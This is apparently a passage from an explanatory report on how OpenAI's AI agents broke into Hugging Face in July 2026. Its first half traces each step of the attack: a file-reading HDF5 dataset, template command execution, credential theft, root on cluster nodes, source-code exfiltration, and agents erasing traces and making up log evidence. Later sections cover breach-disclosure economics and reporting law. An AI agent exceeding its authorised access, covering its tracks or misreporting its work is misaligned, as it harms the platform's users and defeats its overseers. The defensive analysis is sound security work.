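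Cancelling them might only have slowed the agents down, because anyone can normally open an account and upload a dataset. But registration may have been an obstacle for the agents. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation by Swarm traces based on public evidence, reports that the agents tried to build programs to solve the puzzles that keep bots from signing up.

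Earlier, on 26 May, OpenAI agents doing unrelated work had also found six leaked tokens and used them to write to the platform. One agent set up a Space that forwarded web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that these actions were connected to the July intrusion.

### A dataset that returned the worker's own files

HDF5 is a common format for large collections of numbers. Its external raw storage feature lets an HDF5 file refer to another file that holds the numbers instead of containing them itself. This is useful for a laboratory whose measurements already fill many large files. A program that opens the HDF5 file follows the reference automatically.

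Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset whose HDF5 file referred to files on whatever computer opened it. Three minutes later, an automated Hugging Face worker processing the dataset for its preview followed the reference, read its own local files and returned their contents as if they were rows of data.

The files included the worker's source code and its environment variables, settings a program receives when it starts. Hugging Face had put production credentials among those settings. Within half an hour of the first disclosure, the agents were sharing working credentials for Hugging Face and one of its cloud accounts.

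None of this required the worker to run hostile code, so a tool that looked only for such code would have found nothing. Hugging Face did have a defence against a similar attack. When an earlier upload tried to make a worker contact the cloud metadata service, the dataset library refused because the address was not on its list of permitted addresses. But Hatagale points out that the library never checked the local path against this list, because reading a local file does not involve fetching a web address.

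The loader could have rejected any external reference in an uploaded HDF5 file, or allowed only references to the dataset's own folder. Keeping credentials out of the worker would have helped even more, because it would also have limited the damage from methods nobody had foreseen. The agents found one such method that afternoon, when they used a different HDF5 file to make a worker return a small part of its memory.

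### A template that ran commands

The second flaw let the agents run their own commands. Some datasets include a file that lists where each piece of the data is, so a program can fetch only the pieces it needs. This file can contain templates written in Jinja, which is also used for chat templates. Hugging Face's workers evaluated these templates without a sandbox, so a template could reach the operating system.

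An agent first ran a command this way at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. The workers had treated a dataset's description as harmless data. A sandbox would probably have stopped the attack. So would a simpler check, because by Hatagale's account the agent put its code in a field that should have held a number.

The agents then installed a control program on more workers. Every five seconds, the program fetched new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset, ran them and uploaded the results to the same dataset. By OpenAI's count, its agents ran code on 41 workers.

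Companies often limit this kind of control by blocking connections from their servers to unfamiliar outside addresses. That would have closed some of the agents' other channels, which used public websites, but not this one, because a dataset worker has to connect to Hugging Face to do its job. To close this channel, Hugging Face would also have had to limit each worker to the dataset it was currently processing.

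### From one worker to the whole machine

The control program also collected the machine's temporary cloud credentials from the metadata service. Wiz had used the same weakness against Hugging Face's hosted inference in 2024, and Hugging Face said at the time that it had resolved all related issues. Either the repair did not cover the dataset workers or it did not last. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked access to the metadata service from all containers in the cluster only after the July intrusion.

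These credentials let an agent identify itself to Kubernetes as the machine, or node, that the worker was running on, but they were not enough to take over the cluster. When one agent tried to use a node's credentials to list resources across the cluster and read its secrets, Kubernetes denied the requests.

The agents got further through the storage driver, the software that attaches disks to containers. Hatagale explains that the driver's role allowed it to create containers anywhere in the cluster, and that no rule stopped a new container from having full access to the node, the machine it runs on. An agent created such a container and gained root access, meaning complete control of the node.

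OpenAI describes a different last step, in which an agent entered a privileged container that was already running. Both could have happened, because many agents were working at once. The accounts also differ on how far the agents got. Hatagale counts eleven nodes, while OpenAI says its agents had root access on "at least one".

noze dates the privileged container to 19:53 UTC, less than four hours after the first command that OpenAI recorded. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives 4 hours and 53 minutes from the first foothold to root access, presumably counting from an earlier event. Either way, staff had only an afternoon in which to stop the agents before they controlled a whole machine.

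Hugging Face had in effect trusted the storage driver to do nothing except manage storage. It could have given the driver narrower permissions or used an admission policy that makes the cluster reject any container asking for full access to its host. The policy would probably have protected it better, since it can apply no matter which account makes the request. Hugging Face says it has since introduced stricter admission controls.

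### One secret object with 136 keys

Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called secrets. The agents read one that held 136 keys, including a key to the company's internal network and a credential for the tool that manages access to its clusters.

Hugging Face had used that access credential for several clusters. It had also mistakenly put the credential's account in `system:masters`, a built-in Kubernetes group with unlimited rights. Anyone who read the credential therefore had administrator rights on every cluster that accepted it. Hatagale reports that an agent gained administrator rights on two clusters within one second.

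OpenAI describes the result more cautiously. It says the agents listed about 54 possible destinations, used the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster to read its inventory, and created a privileged container in another. They went from running code on one worker to this level of access in less than 13 hours.

If each cluster had had its own credential, with only the rights the tool needed, the damage would have been limited to one cluster. noze considers the shared credential more important than any of the unknown software flaws, and that seems right for the later stages of the intrusion. The agents needed flaws in the dataset loader to get in, but after that they mostly used permissions that Hugging Face had granted to its own software. Such permissions are also easier to find than undiscovered flaws, because an operator can list every account in `system:masters`.

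The stolen secrets also included a signing key, which Hugging Face's services used to prove that identity tokens were genuine. With this key, the agents could make new tokens that the services accepted, and they used one to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account.

If an intruder can make new tokens, the operator has to replace the signing key as well as cancel the stolen tokens. Hatagale recommends keeping such keys in a service or device that signs tokens on request but never releases the key. An intruder might still be able to request signatures, but only while they had access to that service or device.

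### The internal network and the source code

Hugging Face protected its source code partly by requiring users to connect through its virtual private network (VPN), which only approved machines could join. The stolen key let the agents add machines to that network. Late on 12 July, they added the outside server they had been using as a base. Within two hours, they had downloaded four private code repositories.

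The network treated any machine with the key as the company's own. Requiring a person to approve each new machine would have stopped this, but it would be inconvenient because the key was apparently meant for temporary, automated build machines. A key that expired soon after it was issued would have suited them better.

The agents had also obtained permission to change code on GitHub. On 13 July, one of them changed code on a separate branch of a private repository and opened a draft pull request. This caused Hugging Face's build system to run a small program that contacted an outside address. The pull request was closed without being merged, and the change did not reach any release.

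OpenAI does not say who closed the pull request. If Hugging Face's staff did, they caught the change in time, but if the agent closed it after a test, nobody knows whether a reviewer would have noticed the change. Either way, the build system had already run unapproved code. Requiring approval before each such build would have prevented that.

### What the agents took

The agents mainly took material related to their test. According to the summary quoted by Schneier on Security, the only customer content they accessed was in five datasets that seemed to contain exercises or solutions from ExploitGym or an older benchmark, CyberGym. They also read records of searches made on the dataset server. OpenAI also mentions a 16 MB private archive and ten protected rows from a dataset used to evaluate models.

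SANS, a security training organisation, published an account by Rob Lee, who helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem of the incident. Lee reports that Hugging Face said the intruders took no user data. That claim is too strong, because the 731 MB file came from a user's account.

Besides customer content, the agents took many of the company's own secrets, including database passwords, tokens for its messaging service, cloud credentials and dozens of keys for other companies' services. They also read an internal database but did not write to it.

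An intruder who wanted money or disruption could have done much more harm with the same access. The agents tested destructive cloud commands in a mode that checks whether a command would work without running it. Hatagale reports that the cloud provider's permission system denied every real change they attempted. Hugging Face was therefore protected partly by those permissions and partly by the agents' narrow aim.

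### An alert that did not wake anyone

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and says it identified the intrusion by connecting several signals. But Hatagale explains that the system did not rank the resulting alert high enough to page the on-call staff.

noze instead blames a failure to connect the signals. Hatagale's version fits better with the repair that Hugging Face announced, which was to make sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The busiest part of the intrusion, on 11 and 12 July, fell on a weekend. Hugging Face's notice dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. That was also the day its staff cut off the agents' network access.

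According to Lee, many of the early signs were each too minor to trigger a response. The security company Elastic lists clues that an automated agent was responsible, such as repeating an action that had already succeeded or following a skilful exploit with a malformed command. These clues are unreliable on their own, so Elastic recommends using them to interpret other alerts.

The Cloud Security Alliance's paper recommends planting decoy credentials, a promising defence against this kind of intruder because the agents tried out the credentials they found. An honest employee would have little reason to use a decoy, so a single attempt to use one would justify waking someone up.

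### Hosted models that refused to help

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, too many to reconstruct by hand. Its staff first tried leading models hosted by other companies, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze. The models refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code.

Hugging Face complained that the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. This is hard for providers to fix, since an attacker could submit the same material and claim to be investigating a break-in. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

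The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to work out how the agents had encoded the stolen data, with the help of a key the agents had left in their logs. An ordinary text search of the logs had found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. Because the model ran locally, the staff also did not have to send the credentials in the logs to another company.

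Hugging Face and Lee both advise companies to choose and test such a model before they need it. Lee argues that a process for requesting exceptions from a provider is not an adequate substitute. This argument is persuasive for an attack in progress, because even a quick approval could take longer than the agents needed to gain control of a machine. A provider could reduce the delay by approving known security teams in advance, but the teams would still have to send it the stolen credentials.

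### Rebuilding a third of the infrastructure

After the intrusion, Hugging Face closed both routes through the dataset loader, replaced the credentials it knew were affected, and began replacing others as a precaution. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them. OpenAI does not say how many it found, so it is unclear whether any others still worked.

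Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean system images. The agents had scattered pieces of benchmark code across the machines, and staff could not tell these from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. One mistake could have left the intruders with a way back in. Removing the agents' containers one by one would not have worked either, because the agents had set them up to replace themselves.

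Rebuilding a machine takes a lot of effort, but staff can do it without first working out everything the intruder did. This was especially useful here because the agents' notes were unreliable. According to Lee, the logs contained long monologues and evidence partly made up by the agents.

### What "no evidence" can establish

Hugging Face's strongest reassurance is about its published software packages and container images. Staff checked that each one matched its expected hash. This check works even if the logs are incomplete, as long as the agents could not also alter the list of expected hashes.

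The statement that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces is less firm. The agents wrote to public datasets to pass commands and store stolen data, so the statement presumably refers to material that other people had published. A repository's history would show any change to that material, but staff would probably have needed the owner's help to recognise a change made with a stolen token.

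noze reports that Hugging Face's review of its source code found no unauthorised commits or branches, but OpenAI describes a changed branch that somebody later deleted. Both accounts could be accurate if the review covered only what was still in the repositories.

Copying is harder to rule out than tampering, because it leaves the original file unchanged. Hugging Face used records of network traffic to rule out bulk copying from its internal database. Such records show how much data moved between machines, but usually not what the data was. They can provide good evidence that nobody copied a large database, but not that nobody copied a 30-character password. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* similarly notes that finding no bulk extraction in the logs does not mean that no data left the system.

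The recovered actions are also only part of what happened. Hugging Face reconstructed them from the logs of one outside server, and OpenAI's report describes agents that reached the platform by other routes. In September, Swarm traces reported further activity that neither company had made public, including attempts by the agents to remove traces of their work, which makes a lack of evidence for other actions less reassuring.

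The finding that customer losses were limited to five datasets is still fairly credible. It fits what the agents were looking for, and OpenAI's separate investigation describes thefts of the same kind. But the agents collected every credential they could find, so there is no similar reason to think they ignored any particular password or key. The safest course is to replace every secret they could have read, even if the logs don't show that they did.

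## When an operator gains by saying less about a breach

An operator usually learns of a breach before its users do, and may be the only party that knows. Whether it gains by keeping quiet depends mainly on how likely somebody else is to find out.

### Admitting a breach or risking exposure

Suppose that admitting a breach does 10 units of harm to an operator, through lost customers, staff time and bad publicity. If the operator hides the breach and somebody exposes it later, the harm is 30 units, because customers also resent the concealment. If the chance of exposure is *q*, silence does 30*q* units of harm on average. Silence therefore does less harm to the operator than admission when *q* is below one third.

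A legal penalty of 20 for concealment would raise the operator's loss from exposure to 50. The operator would then gain by staying silent only if *q* were under one fifth.

| Chance of exposure | Cost of admitting the breach | Average cost of silence | Average cost of silence with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 20% | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 33% | 10 | 10 | 16.7 |
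| 50% | 10 | 15 | 25 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why penalties do little to deter concealment when exposure is unlikely. At a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to reach 70 before admission became cheaper. At 5%, it would have to reach 170, which might bankrupt a small company.

Governments can also try to make exposure more likely. The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the 2023 break-in at Microsoft's email service, but the US government dissolved it in early 2025. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to restore the board and give it the power to demand evidence.

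The sums so far leave out the users. Suppose an early warning is worth 50 to them, because they can replace their secrets and check their files before a thief does any damage. The operator receives none of this 50. At a 10% chance of exposure, it saves 7 by keeping quiet, while its users lose 50. The combined loss is 53 if the operator stays silent and 10 if it discloses the breach. If the operator had to bear its users' losses as well as its own, it would disclose even with no chance of exposure.

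The gap is probably wider than that, because part of the operator's cost of 10 is business that moves to a competitor, which is a loss to the operator but not to society as a whole. A late warning might still be worth something to users, but at a 10% chance of exposure this makes little difference to the gap.

Operators can also admit a breach but leave out the worst detail. Suppose including the detail would add 4 units to the harm the notice does to the operator, and exposure of the omission would do 15 units of harm. The operator then gains by leaving the detail out if the chance of exposure is below about 27%. That chance is often lower for a detail than for the whole incident, since perhaps only a few employees have read the relevant logs. An operator may therefore do best by publishing a notice that is true but incomplete.

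The chance that a breach will be exposed varies a lot between attacks, and is usually lowest when attackers steal from the operator's internal systems. In July 2026 it turned out to be high even for such a theft, because OpenAI also had evidence of the intrusion. But Hugging Face could hardly have assumed that when it decided to publish its notice.

### Why silence does not give an operator away

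Customers might become suspicious of an operator that says nothing. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed when this suspicion would force everyone to disclose. Suppose every seller knows the quality of its goods and can prove it at no cost, and buyers know this. The sellers with the best goods reveal their quality. Buyers then think less of the silent sellers, so the best of those gain by disclosing too. This continues until only the worst seller has no reason to disclose, and buyers can safely assume the worst of any seller that stays silent.

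The argument fails for breaches because buyers do not know whether there is anything to reveal. An operator that has had no breach is also silent, and it cannot prove that nothing happened. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye showed that managers with bad news can hide among managers with no news. Jung and Kwon extended this result in *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), finding that managers reveal more bad news as investors become more confident that the managers have news.

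Suppose 20 of 100 operators have had a breach and 10 of those disclose it. Then 10 of the 90 silent operators are hiding a breach, so a silent operator has only an 11% chance of having been breached. If customers would lower an operator's rating by 10 points for a known breach, they should lower a silent operator's by about 1.1. A breached operator therefore loses nearly 9 fewer points by keeping quiet, while the 80 operators that had no breach each lose about 1.1.

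Dye's reasoning also predicts that the more harmful breaches stay hidden. Suppose the harm of a breach ranges from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and let *p* be the share of operators that have had one. An operator will disclose a breach only if its harm is below some cut-off *t*, because disclosing a worse one would make the operator look worse than staying silent.

The silent group then contains the 1 − *p* with no breach and the *p*(1 − *t*) with a breach above the cut-off, whose average harm is (1 + *t*)/2. The harm that customers should expect from a silent operator is therefore *p*(1 − *t*)(1 + *t*)/2, divided by 1 − *pt*. An operator exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way, so this expected harm must equal *t*. Solving for *t* gives (1 − √(1 − *p*²))/*p*, which is also the share of breaches that operators disclose:

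| Operators that have had a breach | Breaches that operators disclose |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 72% |
| 100% | 100% |

Customers always hear about the mildest breaches and never about the worst, until everyone knows that every operator has had a breach. Grossman and Milgrom's result then applies again, and no operator can hide how serious its breach was.

This calculation assumes nobody ever exposes a hidden breach, so real companies should disclose more than the table suggests. It also assumes customers draw careful conclusions from silence. Most users of a free platform probably take silence to mean nothing happened, which makes hiding a breach more attractive.

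### What happened to listed companies

The best direct evidence comes from share prices. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that listed companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks they withheld but outsiders later discovered. They counted an attack as withheld only if the company clearly knew about it first.

Companies lost about 0.7% of their share value after attacks they disclosed, and about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered an attack they had withheld. The fall was 4.8% when the company had kept quiet for at least 14 days. The researchers estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already put its likelihood at around 40%. Jung and Kwon would predict roughly this, since managers gain less from silence once people suspect an attack.

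The study gives much stronger support for the claim that companies hide their worst attacks than for any particular chance of exposure below which silence pays. Its figures for the cost of admission (0.7%) and the cost of exposure (3.6%) describe different attacks, and the withheld ones were probably worse. With these figures in the cost model, silence pays when the chance of exposure is under 19%. But if a typical withheld attack would have cost 2% had the company admitted it, silence would have paid at any chance below 56%.

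The 3.6% fall also reflects both the damage from the attack and the market's reaction to the concealment. Amir and colleagues tried to separate the two using differences in disclosure rules between the states where companies were incorporated. This method works only if the rules affect share prices solely through disclosure, which is hard to check. The data also cannot include attacks that companies hid successfully, so nobody knows how often staying silent benefited a company.

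Companies often seem to conceal breaches. Listed companies reported only dozens over the six years of the sample, while Verizon counted more than 20,000 in the American private sector. Many of those 20,000 must have been at unlisted companies, or too small to matter to investors, so the gap overstates how much companies concealed. The researchers still thought the evidence strong enough to recommend tighter disclosure rules.

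Managers may also profit personally from a delay. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading at companies that withheld news of attacks. Managers were less likely to trade before disclosure when state law clearly required them to report an attack than when they could decide for themselves. So a vague rule may both delay bad news and give insiders time to sell.

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) studied the reputational part of the loss in *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*. When attackers took customers' personal financial information, the target's shares fell roughly 1% in the days around the announcement. Shareholders lost far more than the company paid for repairs, lawsuits and fines, which suggests that customers and investors thought less of it after the attack. Sales growth also slowed at large companies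 and retailers. Attacks that exposed no such information had little effect on shareholders.

Other studies also find that share prices fall after a breach is disclosed, but they differ on how much this matters. Arcuri, Brogi and Gandolfi's *How does cyber crime affect firms?* found substantial losses after announcements between 1995 and 2015. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found a short-lived drop after companies' first publicly disclosed hacks, with heavy selling while people were searching for the company on Google. But the companies changed their policies for up to five years afterwards. A brief fall in the share price may therefore understate the cost of a breach, although some of those changes could have been overdue improvements.

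The studies suggest that admitting an ordinary breach costs a listed company fairly little. A manager who fears that disclosure will ruin the company is probably wrong about most breaches, but may be right about the worst ones, which are also the ones users most need to hear about.

### How far this applies to Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a private company, so it has no daily share price that could fall. Investors value it only when it raises money or somebody buys it. Fewer analysts and journalists study private companies, which should also make exposure less likely. For both reasons, a private operator seems to have more to gain from silence than the companies in these studies.

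A model-hosting platform also holds different information, mainly models, datasets and access tokens, and attackers who take those may never get customers' bank details. Kamiya and colleagues' findings imply that such a theft should do little harm to the company's value. I would not rely on that here, because people use a hosting platform because they trust what they download from it, and a breach could damage that trust even if a retailer's loss of card numbers would leave its products as good as before.

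More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, according to NVIDIA. Pulse 2.0's *Nvidia Reportedly Acquiring Hugging Face For $12.9 Billion* puts the platform's annualized revenue at about $150 million, up from around $100 million a couple of months earlier. The money comes from monthly subscriptions and charges for computing and data. Most of the people a breach could harm therefore probably pay little or nothing, and could not reduce the platform's revenue much by leaving.

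Users would also struggle to find an equivalent platform. The analyst Dan Ives told Fortune (2026) that there was "a scarcity in the Hugging Face asset". When users lack substitutes, few will leave, so the operator loses less whether it admits a breach or is exposed. If both losses halve, to 5 and 15, the operator still does better by staying silent when the chance of exposure is under one third. But a fixed penalty has more effect on such an operator. A penalty of 20 lowers the threshold to one seventh, compared with one fifth for an operator whose users can easily leave.

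Enterprise customers have more power because they can negotiate contracts that require prompt notice of a breach, and can move their private models to a cloud provider if the operator violates the contract. This gives the operator a reason to warn its biggest customers privately and tell everyone else less. A private warning would miss many people who need it, including employees whose personal tokens give write access to their employer's repositories.

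Hugging Face's ownership is about to change. According to The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion*, the company has raised more than $395 million since 2016 and was valued at $4.5 billion in 2023, when NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce all invested. In 2025 it reportedly refused a $500 million investment from NVIDIA because the founders wanted to stay independent (Nusca, 2026, *It's official*).

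Then in the summer of 2026 its chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached NVIDIA's Jensen Huang about a sale. Business Insider first reported the takeover interest in late August, according to Fortune (2026), and the companies announced a price of $12.93 billion on 3 September. About $11.9 billion of this will go to stockholders and up to $1 billion to employees who stay.

NVIDIA's Hugging Face deal had not closed by late October. NVIDIA expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, but the US Justice Department is asking whether it would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

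A pending sale raises both the cost of admitting a breach and the expected cost of hiding it. Admitting it could lower the sale price or delay the deal. But a buyer inspects the company closely and may discover what it has hidden, which makes exposure more likely and more costly. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

The effect of the completed deal is easier to predict. A breach that would seriously hurt a company with $150 million in revenue would barely affect the share price of NVIDIA, the world's most valuable company, so investors would put less pressure on the platform to handle a breach well. But NVIDIA would have its own reputation to protect, and because it has promised to keep the platform open to rival chips and models, the owners of those models would watch it carefully.

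### Reasons for delay other than reputation

An operator that says nothing for a week may not know enough yet. When an outside AI agent breaks into a platform, the platform's logs cover only what happened on its own machines. The company that ran the agent has a fuller record. Ticong (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, points out that the operator may have to replace credentials or rebuild systems before it sees that record. The operator also may not know which customers to notify.

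A hasty notice can do harm. If an operator names ten affected repositories and the true number is fifty, the owners of the other forty will think they are safe. This is a reason to publish in stages rather than delay, because users can replace their tokens long before the operator has a complete list of what the intruder read.

Police sometimes ask a company to keep a breach quiet while they pursue the intruder. Amir and colleagues looked for such requests among the withheld attacks in their sample and found none. Some requests may never have become public, but police requests do not seem to be a common reason for companies to withhold breaches.

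Lawyers have a different reason for caution, because anything in a notice may later become evidence. Lawsuits follow almost every breach that becomes public, whether or not the company disclosed it voluntarily, but a company whose breach stays secret avoids them. Legal advice to say little can therefore be sound for the operator and still leave its users worse off, as in the cost model.

Operators have the strongest reason to delay disclosure when a flaw is still unfixed, because a public description would help attackers before users could protect themselves. In October 2026, a leak showed what can happen when details of such a flaw get out early.

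### The leak of PHP's flaws

PHP is a programming language used by around 70% of websites. An outside audit in 2024 found one of two flaws that later proved critical, but nobody knew at the time how to use it to run code on a server. Every possible fix risked breaking other software or causing new problems. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that PHP's security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work stalled and restarted for months.

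In 2026 the security company Calif developed a working attack, and the repair became urgent. The dates below come mostly from Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif reports the flaws to PHP |
| 27 August | PHP opens a private advisory |
| 25 September | Developers propose a repair |
| 18 October | They finish the final version |
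| 20 October | News of the flaws leaks |
| 21 October | PHP releases the repair, a day early |

Secrecy made sense during these 71 days because the repair touched 390 files, and website owners had nothing to install until it was ready. But several parties had to keep the secret, including the researchers and the companies that distribute PHP.

The flaws became public in several places at once. Someone posted about them anonymously, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and the security company watchTowr confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP moved the release forward by a day but could not publish it immediately because it was still packaging the fix.

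In the meantime, website owners heard alarming rumours but got little good advice. Daubois, a member of PHP's security team, found that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details. The most common recommendation was to switch off a setting that mattered for only one of the two flaws. None of the articles Daubois read mentioned the temporary measure for the other flaw that PHP's advisory listed first.

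Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, then published it hours before the official release. The PHP Foundation objected in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified publishing early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports do not withstand scrutiny.

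Who was right depends on what attackers already knew. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak. If those attackers had a working method, secrecy was no longer protecting anyone from them, and Lorenc had a reasonable case. But the attempts may have failed, and the Foundation found no working attack among the programs it examined on the evening of 20 October.

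The result was not as bad as many people had feared. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, but by the end of the month Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted. The secrecy may still have been necessary, since it had held for all but the last day.

A hosting platform can rarely justify a delay of that length. The PHP project had to prepare a fix for millions of machines it did not control. A platform operator can fix its own servers, as Replicate did in less than a day. After a break-in, at least one intruder already knows the method. The operator may still want to hide it from other attackers until the fix is finished, but it can tell users to replace their tokens without explaining how the intruder got in.

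Outsiders also have less influence over when a breach is disclosed than over when a software flaw is. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) treats a flaw's disclosure date as something the maintainer and the person who reported it should agree on. If the maintainer stalls, the reporter can publish anyway. Often nobody outside the company can do the same for a break-in.

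### When candour pays

When an operator has a record of disclosing breaches, its silence is better evidence that it hasn't had one. In the example with 100 operators, silence meant an 11% chance of a breach because only half of the 20 breached operators disclosed. If 90% of them disclosed, 18 would report a breach and 2 of the remaining 82 would be hiding one, so silence would mean only a 2.4% chance.

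But this alone does not make candour profitable. If customers mark an operator down by 10 for a known breach, and by 10 times the probability of a breach for a suspected one, the average operator loses 2 whether or not it is candid. Candid operators lose less when they report nothing, but they lose the full 10 more often, and the two effects cancel out.

The profit must come from the value of the warning. If a fifth of operators have a breach each year and an early warning is worth 50 to users, a reliable promise to warn them is worth 10 a year. Users should prefer a platform that makes this promise, and businesses should be willing to pay more for it. The operator then gets part of the benefit it would otherwise have ignored.

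A promise to disclose breaches is hard to keep when a serious one happens and silence looks less damaging. A contract can help because it gives the customer a claim against an operator that breaks the promise. Users of a free service have to rely on the operator's past behaviour, and they can see only the breaches it admitted. They may therefore think worse of an operator that disclosed its breaches than of a competitor that hid just as many.

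An organisation without customers to lose may find it easier to be candid. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit, publicly blamed "a structural failure" for the stalled repair and asked the companies that depend on PHP to pay for better security. Admitting the failure made its request more convincing.

Hugging Face's experience is encouraging for operators that are considering disclosing a breach. It disclosed the July intrusion, and within two months NVIDIA had agreed to buy it for nearly three times its 2023 valuation. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* mentioned the hacking incident and the platform's rapid growth in the same sentence. The disclosure clearly did not prevent a very good sale, but it may have lowered the price, since nobody knows what NVIDIA would have offered without the breach.

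It probably helped that much of the blame fell on OpenAI. Delangue could publicly call for "radical transparency" from another company, which is more comfortable than explaining an employee's mistake. But Hugging Face could not have relied on that advantage when it published its first notice, because OpenAI had not yet come forward.

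## What the law requires a platform to report, and to whom

Hugging Face published its first notice of the July intrusion three days after cutting off the agents' access. The law probably did not require it to tell the public anything. Most reporting rules apply only to particular kinds of loss, such as stolen bank details or serious harm to a listed company, and many require the report to go to an authority that keeps it confidential.

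### The main reporting duties

These rules might apply to a platform, or to the AI developers whose models it hosts:

| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | Data protection authority | Not usually |
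| GDPR, Article 34 | A breach of personal data likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay | The people affected | Often, through them |
| NIS2 Directive | A significant incident at a cloud provider or other important service | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report after a month | National authority; customers in some cases | Only if the authority or company decides to publish |
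| Cyber Resilience Act | An exploited flaw or severe incident affecting a product sold in the EU | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | National response team, the EU's cybersecurity agency and affected users | Sometimes, through notices to users |
| California's breach law | Theft of listed kinds of personal information | 30 days, with exceptions | Affected residents; the attorney general if there are more than 500 | Yes, for larger breaches |
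| SEC rule | An incident that matters to a listed company's investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does | Investors, in a public filing | Yes |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | A serious incident at a critical-infrastructure company | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | US cybersecurity agency, CISA | No |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident with a frontier AI model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | Only through anonymised yearly summaries |
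| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident with one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | Not usually |

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, defines personal data broadly enough to include a username stored next to an access token. If an intruder copies personal data from a customer's private dataset, the customer usually has the duty to report it. The platform must warn the customer without undue delay, and the customer then has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

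NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important services, is probably the law that best fits a hosting platform. According to the Cyber Resilience Act, it covers cloud services from medium-sized and larger companies, including services that run customers' software. Hugging Face's revenue alone makes it large enough. A 2024 EU regulation includes the theft of a cloud provider's trade secrets among the incidents it classes as significant, so stolen source code could trigger a report even if the intruder took no personal data.

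NIS2 is a directive, so it binds companies only through each country's own law. France, where Hugging Face has its main European office, missed the October 2024 deadline for passing its law.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The newest of these duties took effect on 11 September 2026, two months after the intrusion, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Companies file reports through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the site was live three days later.

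The act regulates products, but most of what a hosting platform does is a service. Under the act, hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market. A platform therefore does not normally have to report a malicious model in someone else's repository.

Hugging Face also develops software that people install, such as the free Transformers library. The act can treat free software as commercial if its developer uses it to earn money from other services. If Transformers does not count as commercial, Hugging Face might still be an "open-source software steward", a category with lighter duties. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that stewards must report to the extent that they are involved in developing the product.

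This could matter a great deal in a supply-chain attack, because an incident is severe if it could lead to malicious code in a product, even if no such code has reached anyone. In July an agent ran its own code on Hugging Face's build system. If an intruder did the same today on the system that builds the Transformers library, and the act covers that library, Hugging Face would probably have to send a warning within 24 hours.

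The act would have done little to get the configuration-file flaw that Pluto found in Transformers onto the public record sooner. According to the recitals reproduced with the European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), companies do not have to report flaws that researchers discover in good faith. The duty begins when a malicious actor exploits a flaw.

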